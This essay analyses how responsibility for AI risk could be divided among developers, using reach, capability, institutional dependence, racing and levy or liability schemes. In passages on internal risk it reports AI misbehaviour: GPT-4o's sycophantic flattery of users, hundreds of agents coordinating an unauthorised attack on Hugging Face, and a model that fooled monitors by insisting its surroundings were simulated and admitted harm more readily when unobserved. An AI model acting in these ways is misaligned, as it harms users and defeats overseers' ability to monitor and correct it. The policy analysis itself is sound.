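The clearest case of reach magnifying a failure is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a harmful decision, 5,000 people would have done so. The same fault in a product with 50 million weekly users would have led 500 people to make one.

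OpenAI's automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

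Unlike the faults that Jones and colleagues forecast, this one was a mild change in the model's general manner, so a suitable test could have found it in a few hundred conversations. OpenAI thinks that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Having many users may therefore have helped cause the fault as well as spread it.

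### Whether small failures add up to a catastrophe

At 20 failures a day, A's model would fail 7,300 times a year. If each failure cost someone $10,000, the total would be $73 million, which is a lot of harm but far from a catastrophe. The average cost would have to be about $137,000 for the total to reach $1 billion. Even then, California's SB 53 would not count this as a catastrophe, because its definition covers only single incidents. Most of A's small failures therefore belong in the total only if the harm being divided includes all damage from misalignment, rather than just catastrophes.

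Separate failures are much more dangerous if they can combine. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face incident with METR, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. By sharing what they found, they achieved far more than any one of them could have.

This happened inside a single company's systems, where thousands of agents could find the same place to leave messages. Customers' conversations are usually separate. But if customers' agents could find each other online, A's share of the risk could be larger than its share of users. A has nine times as many users as B, so with one agent per user it would have about 81 times as many possible pairs of agents. If the risk depended on pairs meeting, A's share of it would be almost 99%.

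Copies of a model can also fail together without communicating, because they share the same faults. The GPT-4o update changed the model's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people in the same few days. If the model had been running payment systems instead of giving advice, a fault affecting every copy at once might have been catastrophic. The harm from this kind of failure depends on what the copies are able to do, so integration into other systems is a better measure than the number of conversations.

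### Whether wide use exposes faults sooner

Wide use can also reduce risk, because users notice faults and complain about them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes public scrutiny as a form of accountability that internal use lacks, since companies often fix a problem once it becomes visible. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy problem within two days of completing the release. The incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May, but the company uncovered the Hugging Face attack only after a security alert on 19 July.

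Suppose people notice and report 1% of failures caused by misalignment, and a developer starts work on a fault after the first report. A's model fails 20 times a day, so A gets its first report after five days on average, while B waits 200 days. By then each model has failed 100 times, so A's reach has made the harm happen faster without increasing it. If the repair takes two more days, roughly as long as OpenAI's did, A's model fails another 40 times and B's once. A's share of the harm from this fault is then 58%, compared with 98% if neither developer ever fixes it.

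This is a substantial argument against dividing misalignment risk by the number of conversations, at least for faults that people can see and developers can repair. It doesn't hold if the first serious failure is irreversible, and it applies only weakly to a model that hides its aims, which might behave perfectly in billions of ordinary conversations and misbehave only where it expected nobody to notice. Anthropic's investigation found a faint hint of this. When researchers questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its incident, it was more willing to admit that it might have done harm if they told it no outside observer would see the answer.

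A developer can also look for faults without waiting for customers to find them. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the attack. According to OpenAI, the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. C could therefore get some of the benefit A gets from its users if it monitored its own model closely and acted on what it found.

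### Why equally capable models can differ in risk

Frontier capability limits how much harm a misaligned model could do, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to try. Anthropic recreated part of the Claude Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If risk depended only on capability, an improved version of a model would normally be more dangerous than the original.

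The same model can also behave differently depending on how a company sets it up. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model would attack the systems around it during a hacking exercise. The rate of such attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, although its capability score would have been the same.

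That result gives a first idea of k, the number of outside users who would create as much risk as a developer's own possession and use of its model. If C ran 1 million hacking exercises without those protections, it could expect as many attacks as it would from more than 100 million exercises with them. Few customers ask for anything like a hacking exercise, so it could take even more ordinary users to create the same risk. But the figure comes from one kind of test at one company, and k would be much smaller for a developer that protected its internal models as well as its public ones.

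The risk from internal use can be broken down in much the same way as misuse risk:

Expected internal harm = number of runs × chance of a harmful attempt × fraction of attempts that monitoring fails to stop × harm per successful attempt

Suppose a new developer, E, has a model exactly as capable as C's and runs it just as often. Shares based on frontier capability would be 50% each. But C's model makes harmful attempts more often, and C's monitors catch fewer of them:

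| | Developer C | Developer E |
|---|---|---|
| Internal runs a year | 10 million | 10 million |
| Harmful attempts per million runs | 8 | 3 |
| Attempts a year | 80 | 30 |
| Fraction that monitoring misses | 50% | 10% |
| Attempts that succeed | 40 | 3 |
| Share of risk | 93% | 7% |

Permissions can matter just as much. If E lets its model change the code that trains the next model and C doesn't, each successful attempt at E might do ten times as much harm, which would raise E's share from 7% to 43%. These are mostly choices about how a company operates, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating developers instead of individual models.

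Monitoring is the hardest of these factors to estimate, because a misaligned model may mislead the monitor too. Anthropic tested new monitors on records of its incidents and found that those designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. The company's live blocking monitors, however, caught such behaviour reliably. A regulator that wanted to give C or E credit for monitoring would need to know which kind of monitor each company used, and on which internal runs.

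## Whether structural risk follows dependence or the race to the frontier

A developer can add to structural risk even if its models work as intended and nobody misuses them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare AI in this respect to the railways of 1914, which also ran as intended and without misuse. On one prominent but disputed account of the First World War, interlocking timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war.

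Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how AI changes the conditions in which people make decisions, and how those conditions affect the way companies build AI. The answers support different measures of a developer's share of risk. If the main danger is that institutions come to depend on AI, a developer's contribution should grow with its reach, and especially with how deeply its systems are integrated. If the main danger is that competition makes companies careless, the developers setting the pace matter most, even if they have no customers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't divide either danger among companies, so calculating shares goes beyond their account.

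### Many institutions, one supplier

The best-known shared failure of recent years involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. A count of users would have made CrowdStrike look unimportant, but many of the affected computers belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

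AI services have also failed together. On 18 November 2025 an error at Cloudflare, which relays and protects a large part of the world's web traffic, cut many people off from ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, with the worst of it lasting about three hours. A hospital that paid for both services so that one could back up the other could have lost both. Cloudflare doesn't develop either model, so its share of such a risk has to be subtracted before the rest is divided among the developers.

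Institutions that share a model can also share its mistakes, which are harder to notice than an outage. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the standard theory, a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. For example, a bank may be right to pick the most accurate model for assessing loans, but if every bank picks it, an applicant whom the model wrongly rejects can't borrow from any of them.

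*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measures how much independence is lost. In the experiment, ten AI agents running on the same model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The number of independent forecasters they are worth depends on the average correlation between their errors:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

The correlation was about 0.68, so the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than an agent working alone (70.2%).

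If institutions' errors were that closely correlated, the 80 hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on developer B's model would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent institutions, and developer A's 20 to almost the same number. Both groups would therefore lose nearly all their independence, and the difference between the developers would be that a mistake in B's model reaches four times as many institutions.

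### Different models, similar mistakes

An institution worried about this could buy its AI from a less popular developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much protection that offers. Using several hundred models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, they compared pairs of models on the questions both got wrong. The two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with about 33% and 13% if they had picked their wrong answers at random.

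A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of such cases, although neither company had disclosed any link between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. On the first leaderboard, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same developer added only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, higher accuracy added about 5 points and having the same developer added about 7.

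Buying from a different developer therefore helps less than it seems to, and may help even less as models improve. So frontier capability also plays a small role in a risk that otherwise depends on reach, because institutions that all use the best available models may make the same mistakes.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measurement of excess agreement depends on how one assumes independent models would behave, and on which models and questions one includes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so two unrelated people would probably also agree on them more than a third of the time. A regulator that based shares on similarity would have to defend its baseline to every developer whose bill it increased.

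Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each employer ranks the same applicants for the same job and interviews the top quarter. With 20 employers, the way they rank applicants makes a large difference to how many people never get an interview:

| How the 20 employers rank applicants | Applicants whom nobody interviews |
|---|---|
| Independently and at random | 0.3% |
| Each with a randomly chosen language model | About 20% |
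| All with the same model | 75% |

The first and last figures follow from arithmetic, since 0.75²⁰ is about 0.3% and employers with identical rankings all interview the same quarter of applicants. Some of the 20% is legitimate, because unsuitable applicants should do badly with every employer. Earlier theoretical work by Peng and Garg, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because about as many people get jobs and those with several offers can choose between them.

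To turn this into shares, suppose the harm depends on how many pairs of institutions fail at the same time, because two hospitals that are both in trouble can't take each other's patients. B's 80 institutions form 3,160 pairs and A's 20 form 190. Another 1,600 pairs contain one institution from each group, and A and B split the responsibility for those equally. The shares then depend on how similar the two models are:

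| How often a failure of one model coincides with a failure of the other | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6% | 94% |
| Half the time | 14% | 86% |
| Always | 20% | 80% |

If the models always fail together, each developer's share of the harm equals its share of dependent institutions. The more the models differ, the more this count understates the larger developer's share of the harm.

### Institutions that no longer need people

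Dependence on AI can be dangerous even if every model does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and workers can force concessions by striking. As AI takes over people's work, they lose that influence. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want, much as some oil states do today. Losing influence in one area also makes losses in others worse, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on influencing laws and public opinion.

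This is an argument about incentives. There is no agreed way to measure how far the process has gone, and it is very hard to assign to individual developers. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 papers on large-scale risks from AI and lists 50 sources of such risks, including unclear responsibility. It concludes that these risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. It takes the view that AI providers should still bear responsibility for harm to society, but doesn't suggest how to divide that responsibility.

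Suppose a government stops listening to workers once taxes on wages supply less than half of its revenue. These taxes supply 70% today. Developer A's models alone would cut that share to 60% and developer B's alone to 55%, but together they would cut it to 45%. Because the share falls below half only when both developers' models are present, the rule that Luo and colleagues use for smoking and asbestos gives each developer half the responsibility. Dividing responsibility in proportion to the work each developer's models replace would give A 40% and B 60%. If B's models alone could cut the share to 45% and A's alone still could not, Luo and colleagues' rule would give B all the responsibility.

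Developers also don't make most of the decisions involved. Employers choose to replace their staff, and governments choose how to tax the companies that benefit. If those choices account for most of the loss, only a small share of unknown size is left to divide among developers.

For that remainder, revenue is probably the least bad basis. It roughly tracks how much paid work a model takes over, whereas in a user count, someone who asks for a recipe counts as much as a company that has automated its accounts department. Frontier capability also matters because it limits which jobs AI can take over. But any precise figure would be set by convention rather than estimated.

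### Scoring dependence as regulators score banks

Dependence on services that could suddenly fail is easier to measure, and bank regulators have long experience with a similar problem. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, developed a score to identify banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. The score gives equal weight to five categories of indicators. For each indicator, regulators divide the bank's figure by the total for a large sample of banks, so the score is an average of shares. A bank with 3% of the total on every indicator scores 300 points, and any bank with at least 130 has to hold extra capital.

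The same method could work for AI developers. The counterparts and percentages below are invented for illustration:

| Category | What banks report | Possible counterpart for AI | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, securities and other exposures | Amount of text the models process | 60% | 40% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | Software companies that build on the models | 30% | 70% |
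| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping and underwriting for others | Institutions that could not switch quickly | 20% | 80% |
| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | AI agents with permission to act in customers' systems | 25% | 75% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | Use by institutions in other countries | 65% | 35% |

The averages are 40% for A and 60% for B, compared with 90% and 10% by number of users. Developer C, whose model only its own staff use, scores zero in every category, which is correct here because no outside institution depends on C.

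Averaging, however, would still give a developer a high score for its size even if all its customers could switch to another model within minutes and its failure would do little harm. The Basel Committee limits how much the substitutability category can add to a bank's score, because the category had more influence than the committee intended. But a score for AI might need to give substitutability more weight.

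One alternative is to estimate how long customers would have to manage without a model. If B's 80 institutions could each switch in a day, they would lose 80 days of service in total after a permanent failure. If A's 20 institutions each needed a month, they would lose 600 days. A's share would be 88%, even though it has a quarter as many dependent institutions as B. Regulators could check such figures by asking hospitals and banks to practise switching.

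### Critical suppliers to finance

Financial regulators in the EU and the UK already have powers over technology companies that many banks depend on. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, the European supervisory authorities can designate a supplier as critical. Their criteria come close to a legal definition of integration: how much damage the supplier's failure would do, how important its financial customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could switch.

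The first EU list, in November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was listed for its cloud services, not its Gemini models. In the UK, the Treasury has had a similar power since January 2025. A year later it had not designated any company, and a parliamentary committee was pressing it to include major AI and cloud providers.

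Like other legal thresholds, these lists can't be used to calculate shares. They also tend to include distributors before developers. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud depends on both companies, but only Amazon was on the list. If Amazon's service failed, the bank might be able to reach Claude another way, but a fault in Claude would affect the bank on any cloud.

### How a leader can make its rivals less careful

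Racing creates risk in a different way, because a company that fears falling behind may do less safety work, which takes time and computing power. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model this in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each team can move faster by skimping on safety and the first to finish determines the outcome. The larger a team's lead, the more careful it can be and still finish first. In the model, risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other's progress.

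Suppose B plans to spend six months testing its next model, which would leave a 1% chance of catastrophe. C then announces its 24-hour model. B cuts testing to two months to catch up, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 3%. The extra 2 percentage points required both C's advance and B's decision, so each developer is responsible for 1 point. B is also responsible for the original point, so it has two-thirds of the risk from its model and C has one-third, even though C has no users and its own model has caused no harm.

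C would not have had this effect if it had kept its progress secret, because developers race in response to what they believe about a rival's frontier capability. A regulator needs scores for unreleased models to estimate risk shares, but it could collect them confidentially, since publishing them could make the race worse.

The company in second place can have the same effect on the leader. If the seven-month doubling time for task length held, C would be about four months ahead of B and could use that time for safety work. If B closed the gap to one month, C would have only one month for that work. The leading public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are only a few points apart on Artificial Analysis' index, so each company may be limiting how careful the others can be. Racing is therefore a reason to measure frontier capability, but it does not justify assigning most of the risk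 to whichever company is narrowly ahead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a safety-minded leader can also help by starting a "Race to the Top". Job candidates who choose Anthropic for some responsible practice are encouraged to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. Amodei accepts that a leader also accelerates the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race to the frontier and the Race to the Top at once. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic could influence its rivals' safety practices from second place, which Amodei also admits.

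A calculation of shares can include the effects of both C's lead and its published safety methods. If those methods reduced the risk from B's model from 3% to 2%, C would have added a net 1 point instead of 2, and its share of the risk from that model would fall from 33% to 25%.

### What happened when developers slowed down

The most direct evidence that competition reduces safety work comes from staff and outside testers. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some of them only days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones, and that people familiar with the process blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI attributed the shorter tests to more efficient methods, including automation.

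The events of 2026 fit a simple racing model less well, because two of the leading companies slowed down voluntarily:

| Month | What a developer did | What a rival did next |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold | Anthropic said it did not need to slow down |
| September | OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals | Amodei publicly called for slower progress |
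| November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model | OpenAI published an essay proposing shared limits |

*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's answer in August. Its title also gives a rare figure for how much compute safety monitoring takes. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do six training runs with the compute that five would take with it, at least for the kinds of work that the monitoring covers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that agreement on a joint pause might be difficult, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* made the same point about getting every frontier developer to agree.

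Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its models' weights and the quality of their alignment. The six-week delay would halve a three-month lead, and Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

OpenAI's essay appeared later the same day (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal is encouraging, but it is not a delay like Anthropic's. The timing also doesn't show that Anthropic's announcement caused the essay, since OpenAI had been discussing slower development for months. As of early December, it was too soon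 to see whether any rival would use the six weeks to catch up.

The delay may have been too small to be a good test. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model suggests that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to dismiss as a normal pause between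 models.

Anthropic's other commitment could have a larger effect. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Lifland's estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout the coming acceleration, and that the longer version, which Amodei wants in law, starts in January 2027:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
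|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right, a developer affects the pace of the race more by how it uses its best model in research than by when it starts training the next one. That supports counting unreleased models when measuring frontier capability, and it suggests assigning a lower share of racing risk to a developer that keeps its best model out of capabilities research.

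### Revenue as a reason to race

The strongest objection to measuring racing by capability is that companies race for customers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account of the Uber crash fits a race for customers better than a contest over technical ability. The engineers feared that a sensitive emergency brake would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and the chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit because of its poor market prospects. Revenue also pays for the computing a company needs to stay in the race.

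On this view, B hurries partly because it wants A's 900 million users. Suppose half of the pressure on B to cut its testing came from C's advance and half from fear of losing customers to A. Of the 2 extra percentage points of risk, B is still responsible for 1, and A and C for half a point each. The shares of the 3% risk from B's model are then 17% for A, 67% for B and 17% for C. Nobody has measured how the pressure divides in practice, and even a company's own managers might not know.

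Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay, according to Parekh. This is weak evidence that customers and shareholders don't always punish caution. It covers only one morning of trading, and investors may have thought the delay would barely hurt Anthropic, as Lifland's estimate of two to three days implies.

Countries compete as well. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and OpenAI lists national competition alongside commercial competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that competition between countries is harder to control than competition within one, because no higher authority governs the competitors. A developer may feel this pressure regardless of its revenue or number of users.

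Removing commercial pressure would not end the race either. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that having no products would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. That may make the company more careful, but if it announced a breakthrough, its rivals would have as much reason to hurry as they would if it sold products.

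## Whether shares should follow cause, benefit or ability to pay

Lawmakers can charge developers in proportions that differ from their shares of the risk. Developer C might create half of a risk, earn nothing from its model and be unable to pay for the damage. Developer B might take in most of the industry's revenue and still lose money. Whether to base shares on revenue or capability therefore depends partly on what the payment is for.

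Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe three purposes of a tax on AI: discouraging a harmful activity by putting a price on it, redistributing AI's costs and gains, and paying for oversight. The purpose affects what to tax. For example, a tax on data centres' electricity use would encourage efficiency, while a tax on the capacity they reserve would encourage steadier demand. Faivre and Cen don't discuss risk shares, but the same reasoning applies to a levy. A levy meant to reduce danger should charge each developer according to its contribution to the danger, while one meant to compensate people who lose from AI could charge those who gain.

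### Three principles from climate ethics

Climate change raises a similar problem, because many countries and companies cause the damage together and some of them are poor. Philosophers have proposed three main principles for dividing the cost. Under the polluter-pays principle, those who caused the harm pay. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gained from the harmful activity pay, even if they took no part in it. Under the ability-to-pay principle, the wealthy pay, regardless of who caused the harm.

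The polluter-pays principle is the closest to a risk share. Nobody can trace a particular cost of climate change to one factory's emissions, so Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, applies the principle to polluters as a group. Together they pay for the whole harm, each in proportion to its contribution. Caney also argues that adopting the beneficiary-pays principle means abandoning the polluter-pays principle, not revising it, since someone can benefit from pollution without causing any. Likewise, if B earns 75% of the AI industry's revenue, that may be a reason for B to pay 75% of a levy, but it doesn't mean B creates 75% of the risk.

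*Climate change and the duties of the advantaged* (Caney, 2010) combines cause with ability to pay. Caney argues that polluters should pay for the harm they caused unless paying would push them below a decent standard of living. That leaves what Caney calls the Remainder, which includes damage from the emissions of the poor and of people who have since died. The wealthy should pay for the Remainder, and those whose wealth came from injustice should pay more. The wealthy may object that the damage isn't their fault, but Caney replies that somebody blameless has to bear the cost, because if the wealthy don't pay, the poor or the victims will.

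If an AI catastrophe cost more than the responsible developer owned, its rivals, taxpayers or the victims would have to bear the rest.

Caney also argues that polluters who could not have known they were causing harm owe no more than they gained by causing it. A developer could rarely use this excuse for a danger that its own safety framework describes. The Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further and hold frontier developers liable without proof of carelessness, because it considers their work abnormally dangerous, like blasting or storing explosives. Caney thinks such strict liability is unfair to people who could not have foreseen the harm, but this objection hardly applies to someone who stores explosives.

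The limit would matter for an unforeseeable fault, and the size of the limit would depend on how a court measured the gain. If B took in $30 billion and spent $35 billion, its gain would be $30 billion measured by revenue but zero measured by profit.

### Whether developers with little revenue should be exempt

Knight objects in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged* (2011) that Caney's exemption gives the poor a "license to pollute". A poor person might heat a home with coal that is slightly cheaper but far dirtier than clean energy, because somebody else would pay for the damage. A small difference in wealth could also decide whether a person owed everything or nothing. In correspondence that Knight reports, Caney answered that people are entitled to the emissions they need to be able to reach a decent standard of living, and are responsible for how they use them. In *Justice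 and the duties of the advantaged* (2011), Caney adds that Knight largely misinterprets his argument.

Neither philosopher is writing about AI here, but Knight's objection fits laws that exempt developers with little revenue. California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer with revenue of $510 million to publish a safety framework, but not one with $490 million. If a levy had the same exemption, C would pay nothing despite causing half the risk, and the levy would give it no reason to reduce that risk.

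The exemption is also harder to justify for a company than for a person. Caney exempts the poor because people should not fall below a decent standard of living, and a company has no standard of living to protect. Exempting start-ups therefore needs a different justification, such as competition or innovation.

Caney's 2005 paper suggests a better way to treat a developer that can't pay yet. Caney thinks a poor country that pollutes and later becomes rich should then pay for the damage. A regulator could likewise record C's unpaid bill as a debt, due when C starts selling its model or another company buys it. C would still have a reason to be careful, unless it expected to go bankrupt first.

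### What revenue measures

Revenue fits the principles of benefit and ability better than it fits cause, but it can be a poor guide even to those. Suppose A makes a profit while B and C spend more than they earn:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $30 billion | $0 |
| Costs | $8 billion | $35 billion | $4 billion |
| Profit or loss | $2 billion profit | $5 billion loss | $4 billion loss |
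| Money in hand | $10 billion | $25 billion | $15 billion |
| Bill by revenue | $250 million | $750 million | $0 |
| Bill by profit | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Bill by money in hand | $200 million | $500 million | $300 million |

The last three rows divide the same $1 billion levy. C can afford $300 million because investors have funded it in the hope that it will be worth much more one day. Its owners benefit if their stock rises in value, which neither revenue nor profit would show. A tax on stock could capture that gain. Faivre and Cen mention a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies and put the proceeds in a public fund.

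The benefits also extend well beyond the developers. B's customers presumably gain more from its model than they pay for it, and much of B's $35 billion in costs goes to companies that supply chips and computing. Under a consistent beneficiary-pays rule, these customers and suppliers would pay too, whereas risk shares divide only the harm attributed to developers.

Ability to pay depends on assets as well as income. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks which AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. It was less clear whether start-ups could, because their assets were mostly algorithms, brands and skilled staff, which are hard to turn into cash when a company fails.

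Those figures are already out of date. Trout puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, but the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even a company with that much revenue might be unable to pay $20 billion, because its ability to pay depends on what it has left after costs and on what its assets would sell for after it had caused a disaster.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports two arguments for making developers liable. The argument from ability to pay is that they can absorb the cost or spread it among their customers. The argument from control is that they can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. Saeri and colleagues similarly connect their panel's view of developers to product-liability law, which holds those closest to the design choices accountable. They add that a safeguard in a single model can reduce many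 risks at once, from cyberattacks to disinformation.

Capability is a better guide to control than revenue is, because the company with the most dangerous model decides how to train, test and protect it. Capability is a less reliable guide when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can no longer add safeguards to other people's copies.

### How each measure changes what developers do

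Under a levy based on revenue, a developer pays less if it keeps a dangerous model but doesn't sell it. Suppose B's best model brings in $20 billion of B's $30 billion in revenue, and B stops selling it but keeps using it for research. B's share of the levy drops from 75% to 50%, although the model could still be stolen or cause harm inside the company. B would be unlikely to give up $20 billion in sales to save $250 million, but the saving would be larger if revenue determined who paid for a catastrophe.

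A more serious weakness is that a revenue share gives no credit for safety. Suppose B spends $200 million a year to cut its safeguard failures from 10% to 1%, as in the earlier example, while A and C stay at 10%. B would still owe $750 million under a levy based on revenue, but a levy based on expected harm would cut its bill from $333 million to about $48 million, saving B more than the safeguards cost.

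But a levy with a fixed total also discourages B from sharing its method. If A and C adopted it too, expected harm would fall to a tenth of its original level, but the three shares would return to 17%, 33% and 50%, raising B's bill back to $333 million. A tax at a fixed rate per unit of expected harm avoids this problem, because each developer's bill depends only on its own risk. But the rate is hard to set. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax based on a poor proxy can charge harmful activity too little or useful activity too much, and they consider the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative.

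A share based on capability would probably discourage testing. If B gave its model worse tools during a test and reported a task length of 8 hours instead of 16, its share would fall from 33% to 20% and its bill by $133 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a similar concern about laws that refer directly to dangerous abilities. The problem may be worse with shares, because every additional hour of reported task length raises a developer's bill under a proportional levy, whereas only results near the threshold affect its duties under a threshold law.

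The same incentive would discourage disclosure, since C could save $500 million a year by hiding its model altogether. Developers also have some reason to disclose, because they often benefit from claiming that their models are powerful. A regulator could charge for an untested model as if it matched the most capable one known, so that testing could only lower the bill. That would help only with models the regulator knew about.

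### Making rivals pay for the rest

Friedman proposes shared residual liability, which would make rivals cover damage that the responsible company can't pay, because any one company's wealth is limited. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying such a sum has little financial reason to prevent the worst disasters, because its losses stop at bankruptcy.

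Friedman proposes dividing the bill by riskiness, with a formula like the one the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge banks, but doesn't say how much weight to give computing power, number of parameters and AI revenue. Friedman's shorter article, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, lists only computing power and revenue.

The weights could determine whether victims are fully compensated. Suppose B causes $45 billion of damage and uses all of its $25 billion to pay for it. A, with $10 billion in hand, and C, with $15 billion, have to cover the other $20 billion:

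| Basis for dividing the $20 billion | A owes | C owes | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 billion | $0 | $10 billion |
| Half revenue, half task length | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Task length | $5 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| Money in hand | $8 billion | $12 billion | $0 |

Dividing the bill in proportion to revenue would bankrupt A and leave victims $10 billion short, even though C has enough money to help. Caney's approach is closest to the last row, because B pays first as the cause of the harm and the others pay according to their wealth. Friedman would use riskiness for the second step as well, so that a safer company owes less after a rival's disaster.

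Shared liability would also give B a reason to share its safety method, because B might otherwise have to pay for a disaster at A or C. Friedman hopes that companies would monitor each other, agree on outside audits and set up joint insurance. This seems optimistic for a developer as secretive as C, and A could end up insuring C's model without ever being allowed to examine it.

The scheme might also encourage recklessness, since a developer would know that its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman mainly proposes charging rivals nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. However, bankruptcy might pass a failed developer's staff and technology to a less careful owner. Friedman therefore considers starting the rivals' payments earlier and treating them as loans that the responsible company must repay.

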